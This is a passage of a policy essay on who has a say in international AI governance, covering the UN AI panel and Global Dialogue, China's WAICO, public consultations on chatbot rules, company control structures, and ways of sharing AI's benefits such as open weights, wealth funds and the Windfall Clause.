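The UN General Assembly created the UN's two AI bodies by consensus in August 2025. The scientific panel's 40 experts come from all five UN regions and serve as individuals. The Associated Press reported that the General Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, over American objections. This is one of the few AI decisions in which poorer countries have outvoted the United States.

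Governments had disagreed over how much influence they should have on the panel afterwards. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the negotiations. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the dispute well but was not a neutral observer.

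Both sides had a good argument. Governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel, which gives the summaries authority but also lets governments delay them. A full cycle takes six or seven years, whereas the AI panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months. But independence from governments doesn't remove every outside interest. Four of the AI panel's 40 experts work mainly for big American technology companies, while a ministry in Dhaka has no link to the panel.

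The panel can only inform. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations. The panel's assessment still helps a government with no experts of its own, because that government can now quote a source that no company or rival state wrote.

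### The Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations counted over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and six heads of state or government. About 30 member states sent nobody. Guterres counted 111 countries that were new to AI discussions. The advisory body had earlier counted 118 countries outside all the AI governance initiatives it reviewed, so most of those countries probably came.

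Some participants from developing countries needed help to attend the meeting, and the UN lists two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and the Slovak foreign ministry as providing it. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the meeting with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, wanted organisers to make a deliberate effort to include people who were missing, according to the Global Network Initiative, a human rights and technology group.

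The UN defines inclusion as a genuine chance to contribute and "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". The 1,532 written submissions allow a rough check of whether contributions shaped the outcome, because the contributors disagreed. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, institutions and infrastructure) first. Most other groups put safety first. The first two of the four areas of agreement in the co-chairs' summary stress capacity. Governments' priorities therefore seem to have shaped the text, though the co-chairs might have chosen the same emphasis anyway.

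The Dialogue's summary contains no decisions, only the co-chairs' own observations, and the UN says the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum. The US sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and growth. Guterres announced a pledge on child safety and a network for capacity-building, but no state gave up any power over AI models or chips.

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could matter more. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that these will feed into a UN review of digital policy that September. The UN describes the Dialogue as an annual event, but participants in a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the General Assembly had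 authorised only one more. The Assembly's members will have to agree to continue the Dialogue.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has offered excluded countries another forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By August it had 37 members, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya, South Africa and Russia, but not India, Nigeria or Bangladesh. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that in November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman counted 38 founding members and said China had been the first to ratify the agreement.

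WAICO plans to train people, match countries' needs with suppliers, and support the UN's work. A Chinese research centre estimates that WAICO's members account for nearly half of the world's population. Based on UN population figures, the share is about 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

A Council will make WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. In August WAICO was still settling its leadership and internal rules, so it is too early to say how much influence small members will have. Equal votes would help, but they might not be enough. Suppose the Council considers a standard for medical AI that Chinese companies wrote. With one vote per member, 20 of the 38 members could reject it. But if a dozen of those 20 depend on Chinese loans or free Chinese models, they may vote for the standard even if their health ministers think it is wrong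 for their clinics. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. A Council decision that China had opposed would be good evidence of pluralism.

Members may also gain influence outside WAICO. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that works on supply chains for chips and minerals. A government courted by two groups can ask each for better terms. But membership didn't protect Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia from American chip policy. All three had joined WAICO months before the US government put them under its new licence requirement in November.

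### Asking the public

Including a government in AI governance doesn't give its citizens a say. Since 2023, AI companies have run experiments that directly ask members of the public for their views.

In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans in 2023 what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements in Polis, an online tool for large discussions, and could add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a written set of principles, and trained one small model on it and another on the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

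Polis ranks statements by their support across groups rather than by their total votes. It sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike. It then calculates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies these shares to get a score, with a small correction for groups with few votes. If 90% of participants belong to one group and 10% to another, a statement supported by 80% of the large group and 20% of the small one has 74% support overall but scores only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A statement that 65% of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42, so it ranks higher.

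This protects a small group well, but only if its members vote alike. Polis groups participants by their opinions, not by race, income or disability. If deaf participants disagree about most things, Polis will spread them across the groups, and the one request they share may look like a minority view in each.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. That model was an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle, on disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3 and credited the project. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long constitution that its own staff wrote, with comments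 from outside experts.

OpenAI began by giving $100,000 each to ten teams in 2023 to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries had applied. The funded teams found that people's views could change often, and that it was hard to bring polarised groups together and to reach people with limited access to digital technology.

A later OpenAI exercise was more clearly linked to its products. In August 2025 the company reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to sensitive questions, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI found broad agreement, revised the Spec in places where people disagreed with it, and explained why it rejected some changes, such as a looser rule on tailored political content. This passes the test better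 than most consultations between governments do, because outsiders can compare the old text with the new one. But OpenAI chose the questions, and the exercise covered only how a model should answer, not which models to release, what to charge or whom to shut out.

### Citizens' assemblies

Members of an assembly chosen by lot have time to hear evidence and change their minds, but their influence depends on what officials do with their advice. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter". He rejected three of its 149 proposals at once, and the government weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government's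 response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council, it brought together 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends to draw up advice on AI for European leaders. Negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act, so the panel came too late to change it, though it might still have influenced how officials applied the law.

### Who controls the companies

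Because companies make the first decisions about advanced AI, a say in how they are run could matter more than a seat at a summit. Outsiders currently seem unlikely to get that say. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public set out a structure that gives ordinary shareholders almost no control, as Fortune explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

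Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds that share, and they keep its voting power even if they give away their other shares, as they have largely pledged to do. The other voters, like Luxembourg, can't change the result, even if they all vote together. The founders' control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

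This structure could protect the public well. Shareholders usually want growth, and founders they can't outvote are freer to delay a risky model. Trustees who own no stock have less reason to put profit first. But the structure gives the public no say, in the United States or abroad. The public doesn't elect the trustees, and when Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it planned for trustees to choose their successors.

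Reserving a seat for an outsider might change less than it appears to. Suppose a trust has five members and African governments choose one of them. That member's vote decides the matter only when the other four split evenly. If those four voted by tossing coins, this would happen in six cases out of 16, but people who chose one another as colleagues will split evenly much less often. The outsider could still persuade them or warn them about something they had missed, so the seat might be worth having, but it would be closer to consultation than to shared control.

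People with formal control can also be pressured into reversing their decisions. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, as it was entitled to do. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. A trust that tried to stop a profitable release on behalf of people in other countries could face the same pressure from employees whose wealth depends on the share price.

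Company heads have better access to governments than most governments do. When the G7 leaders met at Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral to lunch with them. Two African countries, Kenya and Egypt, took part as partners. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has since set up a commission of about 44 members in which leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Namibia and Togo sit with executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. The commission gives a few small states direct access to the companies but no power over them. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

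### Speed

Wide participation takes time, and AI develops quickly. Preparing the first Global Dialogue took eight months. According to the UN panel, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can do doubles every four to seven months, so it could have doubled once or twice during the preparations. A government that finds a dangerous flaw in an AI system can't wait to consult 193 countries before it acts.

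In an emergency, a government can act first and consult afterwards. The American chip rule of November 2026, for example, is still open for comments. A Brazilian university can submit objections, and the rule will pass the participation test if officials answer them in the final version. It would be better still if an emergency measure expired automatically unless officials had heard from the countries affected. Many important decisions are not emergencies. Chip controls have been developing for four years, which is enough time to consult countries such as Brazil.

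### Governments that don't speak for their minorities

Giving more states a vote could make marginalised groups less safe, for instance if a majority of states blocked rules on face recognition because their police forces use it.

Admitting excluded groups to consultations doesn't by itself give them a say. Kiden, Stahl and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI Governance*, told the UN's advisory body that industry representatives had dominated consultation on AI and pushed community groups aside. The paper itself illustrates the difficulty, since it drew on 13 survey responses and a video call with 20 people, whom its writers found through a British research programme.

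The International Labour Organization has used a partial remedy since 1919. Each country sends four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. A workers' delegate can therefore vote against her own government. An AI body could reserve votes in the same way for groups that represent migrants or disabled people. Governments would still try to choose friendly delegates, so the groups would need to pick their own. This would leave out people in countries where independent organisations are illegal, a problem that no voting rule is likely to fix.

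### Secrets

Officials can't show every government how a model would help make a weapon. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI set up a classified process for deciding which frontier models it covers, so most foreign governments can't learn exactly how the process works.

Countries can vote on a dangerous technology without knowing how to build it. Most of the 35 members of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board have no nuclear weapons, but they vote on whether a state has broken its commitments, using inspectors' reports that don't explain how to make a bomb. AI has no comparable inspectorate yet, and a model's weights are easier to copy than a reactor, so the parallel supports sharing conclusions more than sharing access. Much of the subject can also be discussed without a security clearance, including whether an order should apply by nationality, how long it should last and which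 hospitals it would affect.

### Consultation as cover

Arnstein worried that officials would hold a consultation just to say they had held one. The same danger exists in AI, because a company or government can get credit for listening while it keeps control of every decision. Taking part also takes staff away from other work. If a small ministry sends its only AI expert to meetings in Geneva, Shanghai and New York, nobody is left at home to check the software in its benefits office.

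Before taking part, critics can ask for a draft to read, some control over the agenda, a written answer to each proposal, and the right to publish their disagreement. These terms reduce the risk that their participation will be counted as consent. If the organisers refuse, staying away may be the better choice, since absence at least can't be counted that way.

Weak participation can also lead to stronger participation. In Geneva, governments gave speeches and the co-chairs summarized them as they understood them. In the talks linked to the New York meeting, which Saint Kitts and Nevis will help to run, the same governments are supposed to agree on a text. Countries that were only consulted in 2026 will then be able to withhold their agreement until the wording changes. The United States and China will be able to do the same, so the text may end up as weak as the one from New Delhi.

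## Ways to share the benefits

A country can benefit from AI without having any say in how others govern it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as deliberate work to bring AI's economic and social gains to people in other countries, or to bring them sooner. By this definition, a company that only sells subscriptions abroad at its normal price is not sharing benefits, even if its customers find the subscriptions useful.

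Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives for sharing the benefits of AI. The first is development, which includes better public services and help for workers whose jobs AI takes over. The second is self-determination, a country's ability to build, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own people. The third is geopolitical. A powerful state may share AI to win allies, open markets for its companies or obtain security commitments.

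These motives can conflict. Suppose an American company gives Malawi's health ministry free use of a diagnostic model. An aid official would be pleased if patients recovered sooner. A Malawian minister who cared about self-determination might object that the country's own programmers had learned nothing, and an American diplomat might care mostly that the ministry hadn't chosen a Chinese supplier.

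### What changes hands

The proposals fall into three groups: sharing the inputs needed to build AI, sharing the use of finished models, and sharing money or ownership.

| What people receive | Who usually pays | Who controls it afterwards | A common way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing credits | Cloud companies, donors | The cloud company | Credits expire unused |
| Training | Donors, companies | The people trained | Graduates emigrate |
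| Free or cheap use of a model | The developer, donors | The developer | The offer ends |
| Open weights | The developer | Anyone with a copy | Users can't afford to run them |
| Cash or dividends | Companies, taxpayers | The recipient | Donors give little, or officials take it |

A cloud company can cancel computing credits within hours, whereas nobody can take back open weights once they are released. A hospital that fears suddenly losing access will therefore prefer weights, and a security official who fears misuse will prefer credits.

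### Compute, training and data

A donor can share compute by buying chips for a university or by paying for time on machines elsewhere. Governments could also pool their money, as European states did for particle physics at CERN, and agree on rules for who can use the machines. The United States, Britain and the EU already fund public computing for researchers, but Dennis and colleagues point out that these programs are concentrated in rich countries.

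The value of donated computing time is easy to overstate. In a hypothetical example, a cloud company gives African universities credits with a list price of $10 million, which would cost the company $4 million to provide in full. The universities have few engineers and use only a third of the credits before they expire, so the company spends about $1.3 million but can still announce a $10 million gift.

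The universities' problem is common because each input depends on the others. Chips are of little use without engineers, who in turn need data and a steady electricity supply. A donor who wants the credits used may also have to pay salaries.

Training can't be taken back once someone has received it, but trained people may move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only one in five AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Those who left may send money home or return later with more experience, but a programme meant to staff Indian laboratories would have done better to fund jobs as well as courses.

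Data is cheaper to share than chips, and some of it stays useful for longer. In September 2026, 60 organisations set a goal of helping more than 3 billion people use AI in their own language and voice within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). They include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. They plan to do this by coordinating existing work better (Pollard, *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI*, 2026). Mark Suzman, who runs the Gates Foundation, said the language data would be worth building even if AI development stopped now. He is probably right, since good recordings of spoken Hausa, for example, will be useful whichever company has the best model.

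If the recordings are free for everyone, though, the richest companies can use them too, and the speakers may get nothing except the chance to buy the product. One remedy is a data trust, which would license the recordings to developers and collect a percentage of their revenue for the people who supplied the data. This works only if developers want the language enough to pay for it, and for the smallest languages they may not.

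### Free and cheap access

In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription came to at least a fifth of the average annual income in countries the World Bank classed as low-income.

A company can make money in poorer countries by charging $4 to customers who wouldn't pay $20, provided that serving each one costs less than $4. In August 2025, OpenAI began selling a more limited plan in India for 399 rupees a month, then about $4.50. Companies worry that customers in rich countries will disguise their location to get the lower price. They also have to limit heavy use, which can cost more than the subscription brings in.

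The developer usually bears the cost of free access and decides how long it lasts. Dennis and colleagues suspect that some companies already charge less than their costs to attract users. This benefits users, but the company may charge more once it has enough of them. A teacher who has built a year of lessons around a free chatbot would then have to pay or redo the lessons.

Donors could pay for AI tools in poor countries, as they do for vaccines through Gavi, an international alliance. They could also make an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. For instance, donors might promise $50 million for an AI tool that advises midwives in Hausa and passes an independent clinical trial. Donors would pay only if the tool worked, so developers would bear the financial risk of failure. The trial's location would matter, because a tool can do well in a teaching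 hospital but be useless in a village clinic where the internet connection drops every hour.

Falling prices could make some subsidies unnecessary. In early 2025, sending a leading model a million tokens and receiving a million back cost about $18, or 17% of Ethiopia's monthly GDP per person. If the same work soon costs a few cents, donors would do better to spend on electricity and internet connections, which aren't getting cheaper nearly as fast.

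### Open-weight models and digital public goods

With open weights, the developer pays for training once and users pay to run the model. A firm in Nairobi can adapt the model to Swahili, run it without an internet connection and keep using it if a foreign government later restricts access. People have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 and similar models hundreds of millions of times, in more than 150 countries. But downloads are a poor measure of benefit, because one engineer may download the same model 50 times and a single copy on a hospital server may help thousands of patients.

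Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A model's weights are non-rival because another copy takes nothing from existing users, but computing time is rival because a chip processing a nurse's request can't process a trader's at the same moment. Open weights therefore remove the licence fee, but users still have to find and pay for machines to run the model.

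A digital public good is open software, data, standards or content that meets certain safeguards and supports the UN's development goals. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies them so that governments can find and reuse them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Alliance has not yet recognised any AI system under its standard, though it is adapting the standard to cover AI.

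One difficulty is deciding how open an AI system must be. Publishing the code is mostly enough to make ordinary software open, but an AI system also depends on its weights and training data. If a model learned from patients' records, publishing everything would violate their privacy. Stinckwich and colleagues treat openness as a matter of degree. They also recommend that funders consider regular reports on results when deciding whether to renew support, instead of relying on the original certificate. Their evidence comes from interviews, a workshop and a survey of 37 people, which is enough to identify problems but not to measure how common they are.

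The supply of open models also depends on companies that can stop releasing them. A developer may publish weights while it is trying to catch up and then keep its best model private once it is ahead. Existing copies would still work, but they would fall further behind each month.

### Public wealth funds and dividends

A public wealth fund holds investments on behalf of a population. Alaska, for example, invests part of its oil income and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Dennis and colleagues describe a version for AI called the AI Growth Bond. A public body or a group of governments would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally.

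One attraction is that the fund would work like insurance. If AI companies became enormously profitable, perhaps by replacing many workers, the fund would grow just when those workers needed help. If AI disappointed investors, the fund would lose money, but fewer people would have lost their jobs to AI.

How much a fund can help depends largely on its size. Suppose a global fund owned $500 billion of AI shares and paid out 4%, or $20 billion, a year. Shared among all 8.2 billion people, that would be about $2.40 each a year. Shared among the poorest tenth, it would be about $24 each, or eight days' income for someone living on $3 a day. A fund that size would do real good but would not replace lost wages.

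Taxpayers would pay for the shares unless companies donated them or governments collected some taxes in shares. The countries that can best afford to start a fund therefore need it least, and their voters may want to keep the dividends at home, as Alaska's do. Governments might also buy just before share prices fall. A government that owned much of the AI industry would earn more if it regulated the industry lightly. An independent manager could keep ministers from choosing the shares, but the treasury would still want the dividends.

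A simpler method is to tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid. This needs no new institution, and legislatures can control the money. The weakness is political, since only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in 2023. Pollard reports that 26 of the 34 wealthiest countries cut their aid in 2025.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. Like an income tax, the clause would apply higher rates to higher bands of profit. The bands would depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so that inflation and ordinary growth don't trigger the clause.

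In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Band, as a share of world output | Profit in the band | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

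The company would give away just under 10% of its profit, which is more than twice what rich countries now spend on aid each year.

A company might agree to this while a windfall is still unlikely, because the expected cost is low. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of such profits by 2060, and they discount the future payments at roughly 10% a year. They put the expected cost at $649 million in 2019, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The estimate is sensitive to the discount rate, and at exactly 10% it is nearly $1 billion. A low expected cost also makes the promise easier to defend in court, because American directors have to act in their company's interest and courts usually allow gifts that looked reasonable at the time directors approved them.

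This argument gets weaker as the windfall becomes more likely. If the chance were 20% and nothing else changed, the expected cost would be about $13 billion, and shareholders would be much more likely to object. So the best time to ask companies to sign was before anyone took such profits seriously.

The clause would raise nothing from Anthropic today. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Doubling that gives about $8 billion a year, a fifteenth of the threshold. Cash flow isn't the same as profit, but no reasonable measure of profit would reach the threshold. Anthropic's accounts show a loss of about $80 billion, because certain notes it issued became more valuable as its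 share price rose. It also has $131 billion on hand, but it raised most of that from investors, and the clause applies only to profits.

Even a company with a profit of $200 billion would owe only $800 million, or 0.4%. O'Keefe and colleagues intended this because they wanted a safeguard against extreme concentration that would not handicap the companies that signed. Getting AI companies to share their profits in the next few years would require a different mechanism.

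A less obvious weakness of the bands is that they collect much less when profits are split among several companies. Suppose AI profits reach 9% of today's world output, or $10.8 trillion. If one company earns all of it, it owes about $1.9 trillion. If ten companies earn equal parts, each stays below the 20% band, and together they owe only $96 billion, a twentieth as much. Applying the bands to the whole industry's profits would fix this, but each company's bill would then depend on its rivals' profits.

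A common objection to a windfall clause is that governments should just tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation may be better overall, and say that the clause could reduce a company's payments if its combined bill for taxes and the clause became too high. But they argue that a clause needs only companies to agree, not political majorities, and that the money can cross borders more easily than tax revenue. Seger and colleagues note a concern that taxes might not be enough if a few laboratories earned monopoly profits.

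Companies might also avoid paying, for example by moving profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed. A good contract could close the obvious loopholes and let outsiders inspect the accounts, but it would have to hold up for decades against a company with excellent lawyers. Dennis and colleagues found only one AI company, OpenAI, with a comparable limit on profits in early 2025, and it was already planning to abandon that limit.

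### OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a profit-making arm in 2019. It capped investors' returns and promised everything above the cap to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so one who put in $10 million could keep at most $1 billion.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this system with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the stake at about $130 billion and wrote that the foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a certain valuation. Taylor chairs the boards of both the company and the foundation.

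Whether the public gained from the change depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. In a simplified example, investors put in $10 billion, so a cap of 100 times lets them keep $1 trillion. If the company eventually returns $500 billion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the cap but $130 billion from a 26% stake. If it returns $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $4 trillion under the cap and $1.3 trillion from the stake. The stake is worth more to the nonprofit only if total returns are below about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI's real caps varied between investors, so the actual threshold would be different, but the foundation similarly got wealth it could use sooner and gave up most of the extreme windfall that the cap was meant to share.

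Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing. At the end of 2025, the foundation held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth $167 billion. It gave about $41 million that year to more than 200 organisations, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at year-end. That ratio is a harsh measure of its giving, because the foundation started the year with only $14 million on hand and didn't receive its stake until October.

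The OpenAI Foundation's spending rose in 2026. In March OpenAI announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, which The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes as an early part of a $25 billion commitment from the previous October. By December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

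The foundation has therefore nearly kept pace with its plan, but the plan is small for its wealth, since $1 billion is only 0.6% of what it held at the end of 2025. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so that rule doesn't cover it, and selling billions of dollars of shares in a private company takes time.

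These totals don't show how much reached people in poor countries. The OpenAI Foundation lists three main programmes: curing diseases, making society more resilient to AI's risks, and helping civil society use AI. Its 2026 projects include forecasts for smallholder farmers and work on voice technology. A cure for a common disease could help the world's poor more than all the other projects together, if they could afford the treatment.

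### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which is presumably almost all in Anthropic shares. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. The company's valuation has since risen from $183 billion to $965 billion. If the founders' holdings rose in proportion, the pledge is now worth roughly $110 billion, or somewhat less if new investors have diluted their stakes. Other employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has said it will match their donations.

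The founders have announced what percentage they will give, but there is no comparable public figure for what they have given so far. They may not be able to spend much of the money yet. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, shows that the company had not yet started selling shares to the public. The founders will also choose the causes. They could keep their promise by giving all the money to AI safety research in California, which would benefit a farmer in Malawi only indirectly.

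Anthropic itself runs smaller programmes, including Claude Corps, which pays fellows to work at nonprofits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had promised at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant each, along with free credits for Claude. The grants total at least $4 million, about 1/250,000 of the company's value. A small charity would probably benefit more from a trained person who stays for months than from the cash.

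The Gates Foundation has pledged $1 billion over two years for AI in local languages, health, education and farming (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*). That roughly matches what the OpenAI Foundation approved in eight months, but the Gates Foundation directs its money much more explicitly at poor people.

### What governments offer

Governments have announced many programmes for poorer countries, but they publish far less about what those programmes have delivered.

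In 2024 the Biden administration's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI promised $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. A year earlier, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners had committed about the same amount to AI projects in Africa. One of the few figures for approved help comes from the US Export-Import Bank, which authorised almost $8 million for AI technology from January 2020 to September 2023, about $2 million a year. The bank finances foreign purchases of American goods, so this money helped American exporters as well as their customers.

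The Trump administration has used chip sales as a diplomatic tool in the Gulf, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Some Gulf companies have moved towards American partners in response, although the region still uses a good deal of Chinese equipment. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates can pay for the chips, so these deals do little for poor countries unless the Gulf states share some of the benefit with them.

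In 2024, the Emirati AI company G42 joined Microsoft in a $1 billion digital initiative for Kenya, which included a laboratory in Nairobi for local entrepreneurs. The money is a planned investment, not a gift, and Kenyans will gain most if the initiative's data centres serve local firms at prices they can afford.

China's most useful offer is probably its open-weight models. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) examines them as part of China's AI diplomacy. In September 2026, President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of large emerging economies, with cooperation on language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026). The community is only a proposal, but programmers in other countries can already download the models without going through diplomatic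 channels.

India both receives and supplies AI. The government's IndiaAI programme supports local applications built on open models, and Dhanani counts India among the states expanding what they offer to other countries. An Indian tool for small farmers may suit Bangladesh better than one designed in California, since India and Bangladesh share crops and a major language.

### Dependence on the giver

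A gift can leave a country worse off if the giver takes it back. Suppose a ministry dismisses its translators because a foreign company provides free translation software, and the company withdraws it two years later. The ministry then has neither the translators nor the software. Some gifts come with terms that keep recipients dependent, such as a ban on building competing models or a requirement to use the giver's cloud. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, clauses on intellectual property made it harder for some countries to adapt the clean technology they received.

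One reply to concerns about dependence is that few countries can avoid it altogether, so the aim should be to make it less dangerous. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) uses the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates to argue that complete independence is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not rely on the United States or China. A ministry that uses free translation software could insist on a year's notice before the service ends, and keep enough translators to check the output. Open weights and staff training help most, because the provider can't take them back.

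Money also makes recipients dependent, but it leaves them more choices. A health ministry that loses a cash grant has to cut something, but it can decide what to cut.

### Strategic strings

Powerful states may share AI to gain support against their rivals. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) describes a leaked draft letter, seen by Reuters, in which the US State Department planned to tell dozens of countries that joining China's AI framework would exclude them from an American-led coalition. The article was written for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with a strong motive to make the US plan look bad, but its description of the letter comes from Reuters.

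Competition between providers can also help recipients such as Kazakhstan, which has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) reports that the country benefits from both American and Chinese investment, but calls its position "very precarious". Kazakhstan would lose its leverage if either side forced it to choose, as the State Department's letter was presumably meant to do. Countries that neither side is courting don't have this leverage.

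A donor can reasonably require a hospital to test a diagnostic model on local patients before using it, because this protects the patients. But if the donor also forbids the hospital to buy from a rival supplier, that condition protects the donor. One way to judge a condition is to ask whether the recipient would benefit from it if the donor had no rivals. Publishing the terms would let journalists and opposition parties ask the same question.

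### Misuse of open models

Releasing a model's weights openly can't be undone. Criminals can use the same model that a clinic uses, and their victims may well be in poor countries, which have less money to defend themselves or recover. Open release is therefore a bad way to share the benefits of a model that can help make a biological weapon.

This objection is strong for the most dangerous models but weak for most others. A model that recognises crop diseases from photographs gives an attacker very little. As with the Fable bypass, the risk of releasing a general-purpose model depends mainly on what it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Releasing a model that is far better at hacking than any free one could do great harm.

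A developer can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It can let clinics use a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. A clinic that only wants leaflets translated would lose little by waiting six months for the weights. But delay helps only with dangers that defenders can fix, such as software flaws. Nobody can patch the human body against a new virus, so some weights should stay private indefinitely, though clinics could still use those models for translation through the developer's servers.

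### Gains for local elites

Benefits that reach a poor country may not reach its poor people. Computing credits go first to those who can write a good application, mostly engineers and companies in the capital. The IMF working paper found that the savings from Claude in developing economies already go mainly to a small group of professionals. Officials may also steer contracts to their friends.

Suppose a donor gives a country 10,000 free AI subscriptions for schools. Private schools in the capital have computers and fast internet, so they take 7,000. The programme correctly reports that every subscription is in use, but the gap between rich and poor pupils widens. The donor could have reserved subscriptions for rural schools, but half of those schools have no internet connection. To reach them, the donor would have had to pay for connections first and accept a smaller number of subscriptions.

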